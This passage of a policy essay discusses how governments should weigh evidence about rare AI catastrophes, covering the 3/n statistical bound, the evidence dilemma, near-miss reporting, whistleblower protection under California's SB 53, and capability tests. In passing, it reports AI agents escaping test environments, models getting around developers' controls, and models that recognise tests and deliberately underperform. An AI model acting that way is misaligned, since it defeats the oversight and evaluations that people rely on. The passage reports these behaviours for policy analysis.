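Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If AI agents complete a billion tasks without a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on the catastrophe rate is three in a billion. At that rate, the next billion tasks would bring three catastrophes on average, and ten billion tasks would bring 30. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the record isn't enough to determine which. At a rate of 0.7 in a billion, for example, a billion tasks would pass without a catastrophe about half the time.

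Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew safely nine times before it broke apart in 1986. After nine safe flights, the exact 95% upper bound on the chance of disaster on the tenth was 28%. The whole shuttle fleet had flown safely 24 times by then, which lowers the bound to about 12%. Over 30 years the shuttles flew 135 missions and lost two, a rate of about 1.5%, which the early record was too short to rule out.

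The bound also assumes that future uses will resemble past ones, and that assumption fails for a new model or a new kind of use. If the newest model performed only 10 million of the billion safe tasks, the bound for that model alone is three in 10 million, which is 100 times weaker. A billion safe office tasks are little evidence that an agent can safely control equipment in a power station. Some of the older evidence is still relevant because successive models share designs and safeguards, but nobody knows how much of it is. Developers usually release a model because it can do something its predecessors could not, and the old record is least informative about those new abilities.

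The uses are also not fully independent. Bengio and colleagues warn that a small number of models now support products in healthcare, finance and education, so a single fault can spread to all of them. If one bad update could cause a catastrophe everywhere at once, the bound on the risk depends on the number of updates. After 50 safe updates, that bound is about 6% per update, even if people have used the system billions of times.

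### How much evidence should come before a rule?

Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may impose useless or harmful rules, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Guha and colleagues would have governments gather reports of actual harm before choosing a more ambitious scheme, though they don't argue that governments must wait for victims before doing anything. In *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a Stanford HAI policy brief on their work, they warn that a hurried rule may not address the harm that prompted it, or may conflict with other public goals. For instance, a licence for the largest models would do nothing about a small recruitment tool that discriminates.

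In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the stronger argument that forecasts of an AI catastrophe are personal judgements, because there are no past cases or precise model to base them on. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from earlier crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe often differ by factors of ten or more. Narayanan and Kapoor think a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

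Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes right. But in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they ask for stronger reasons when a rule rests on predicted harm, burdens companies that did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They recall that after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the first draft of a US bill would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, for example by finding security flaws in hospitals' software and screening orders for synthetic biological material. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI.

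Casper and colleagues reply that a high standard of evidence systematically favours harms that are easy to measure and have happened before. Companies also control much of the evidence, and other industries have used calls for more research to delay regulation. In 1965 a doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, later described the demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay". The argument for waiting for stronger evidence isn't wrong just because companies can abuse it, and governments can also act too soon, as they did with the restrictions on encryption.

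The most useful part of the reply is its distinction between substantive and process rules. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do with an AI system, for example by banning a release. *Process* rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register a model, assess its risks or report incidents. Weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because process rules produce evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures. By their count, in February 2025 Britain and Canada each had only one, a national AI institute, and only the EU, among seven jurisdictions, had enacted incident reporting.

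One of their targets is a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, which argued that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence. But the California report that Bommasani helped to lead in 2025 takes a position close to theirs. Bommasani and colleagues count historical comparisons, simulations and adversarial tests as evidence, and note that people can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without seeing one explode. They recommend policies that generate evidence, including transparency rules, protection for whistleblowers and adverse event reporting.

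Almost everyone in the dispute supports such policies. Narayanan and Kapoor include adverse event reporting and whistleblower protection among the measures that would help no matter how AI develops. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among researchers around the world, also favours reporting by frontier developers as a way to generate evidence. The disagreement is over whether to restrict a product that has not yet hurt anyone.

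Suppose a restriction would cost $10 billion a year and halve the chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. On a simple comparison of costs, the restriction is worthwhile if the yearly chance of the catastrophe is above

$10 billion ÷ (0.5 × $10 trillion) = 0.2%

By the 3/*n* rule, it would take 1,500 years without a catastrophe to rule out a yearly chance of 0.2%. For this kind of risk, a government that insists on demonstrated harm is in effect deciding to wait until after the disaster to act. But as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, supporters of the restriction can't show that the chance is 0.2% rather than 0.002%. They would also question whether the restriction would halve the risk. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so limits on a few companies might gain little time.

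The disagreement is therefore partly about whether restrictions work, which evidence could partly settle, and partly about who has to prove their case when nobody can estimate the odds, which is a matter of values. The legal scholar Noam Kolt would give extra weight to the worst outcomes, because policymakers tend to dismiss risks that seem improbable or are hard to quantify. Waiting for demonstrated harm is sensible when the first cases would be small and the government could still change course, but it is a poor standard when the first case could be catastrophic.

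### Near misses and whistleblowers

The space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986 when a seal in a booster rocket failed. Hot gas had already damaged such seals on earlier shuttle flights. That damage would have appeared in a record of near misses, but not in a record of deaths and injuries. Engineers warned about the seals, but the run of successful launches made their warnings easier to dismiss, so a record of near misses helps only if somebody acts on it.

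Near misses can also improve estimates of rare events. Suppose 100,000 agent runs include ten escapes from a test environment and no catastrophe. The absence of catastrophes alone gives an upper bound on the catastrophe rate of three in 100,000 runs. If one escape in 100 would lead to a catastrophe, the ten escapes suggest a rate of about one in a million runs. The "one in 100" is a guess, but investigators can improve it by studying the escapes.

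California may start to collect more of these cases. An executive order directs state officials to recommend changes to SB 53, including a definition of reportable incidents that would cover the Hugging Face break-in. The Institute for Law & AI proposes that developers report whenever a model gets around their controls or carries out a cyberattack on its own, whether or not anyone is harmed. Developers would also have to report other near misses they believe are important for public safety. The first duty would be easier to enforce because it depends on observable events, not on the developer's opinion. The institute would also require developers to have reasonable procedures for detecting incidents and to keep the evidence for five years. Without these requirements, a near-miss rule would rely on developers even more than a rule on actual harm does, because near misses leave no victims who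 could report them.

Whistleblowers can report what a company has decided not to disclose. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California protects any employee who reports a violation of the law. SB 53 extends protection to reports of catastrophic risk and requires internal channels for raising concerns. But the added protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who saw something dangerous but legal could be less well protected. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law with recognising that employees need a secure way to report concerns.

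Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns businesses not to put dangers in writing. If staff follow that advice, a whistleblower may have no proof to hand over. A duty to document risks would therefore make whistleblower protection more valuable.

### Tests, forecasts and rules triggered in advance

Capability tests measure what a model can do, whether or not anyone has used it for that. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. There had been no such incident, so incident reports could not have prompted that decision.

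These tests can also miss dangers. Models increasingly recognise when they are in a test, and in experiments some have deliberately performed below their ability. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models.

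Forecasting requires the least help from developers. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest against forecasts of a unique disaster, which nobody can check until it is too late. It is weaker against a forecast that AI agents will be able to complete a certain kind of cyberattack within a year, because anyone can check after a year whether the forecast was right. Governments can use such forecasts to decide what to prepare for without treating them as precise probabilities.

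Legislators can also agree in advance on the evidence that would justify a restriction. For example, a law could require official approval for a model's release if an independent test shows that the model can guide a novice through the hardest steps of making a dangerous virus. Sceptics and those who fear delay would still have to agree on the test. But the law would guarantee sceptics that no restriction applies without evidence, and those who fear delay would not have to wait years for a new law once the evidence appeared.

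Developers already have voluntary versions of such rules. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, many of which say what the company will do if a model reaches a certain level of ability. The frameworks cover different risks and set different thresholds, and the company usually decides whether its own model has crossed a threshold. A company that must stop when it finds a dangerous ability has a reason not to look for one. The law could reverse that incentive by applying the restriction until an independent tester has shown that the model is below the threshold.

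Thresholds can also go out of date. The Institute for Law & AI expects smaller models to outperform today's best ones as training becomes more efficient. It notes that public data do not show whether the main model in the Hugging Face break-in was large enough for SB 53 to cover.

All five remedies depend on developers to some extent, near-miss reports the most and forecasts the least.

| Remedy | What the government needs from inside the company | How it could rely less on the company's goodwill |
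|---|---|---|
| Near-miss reports | Most of the events, because nobody outside was hurt | Inspect logs, and take reports from owners of systems that an agent entered |
| Whistleblowers | An employee who knows about the problem and is willing to speak | Protect all staff and contractors, and require written risk assessments |
| Capability tests | Unreleased models, and versions without safeguards | Give a public institute a legal right of access |
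| Forecasts | Results from unreleased models, for the most accurate forecasts | Use public models and published trends, and accept more uncertainty |
| Rules triggered in advance | Test results, if the company runs the tests | Use independent tests and reports from outside the company as triggers |
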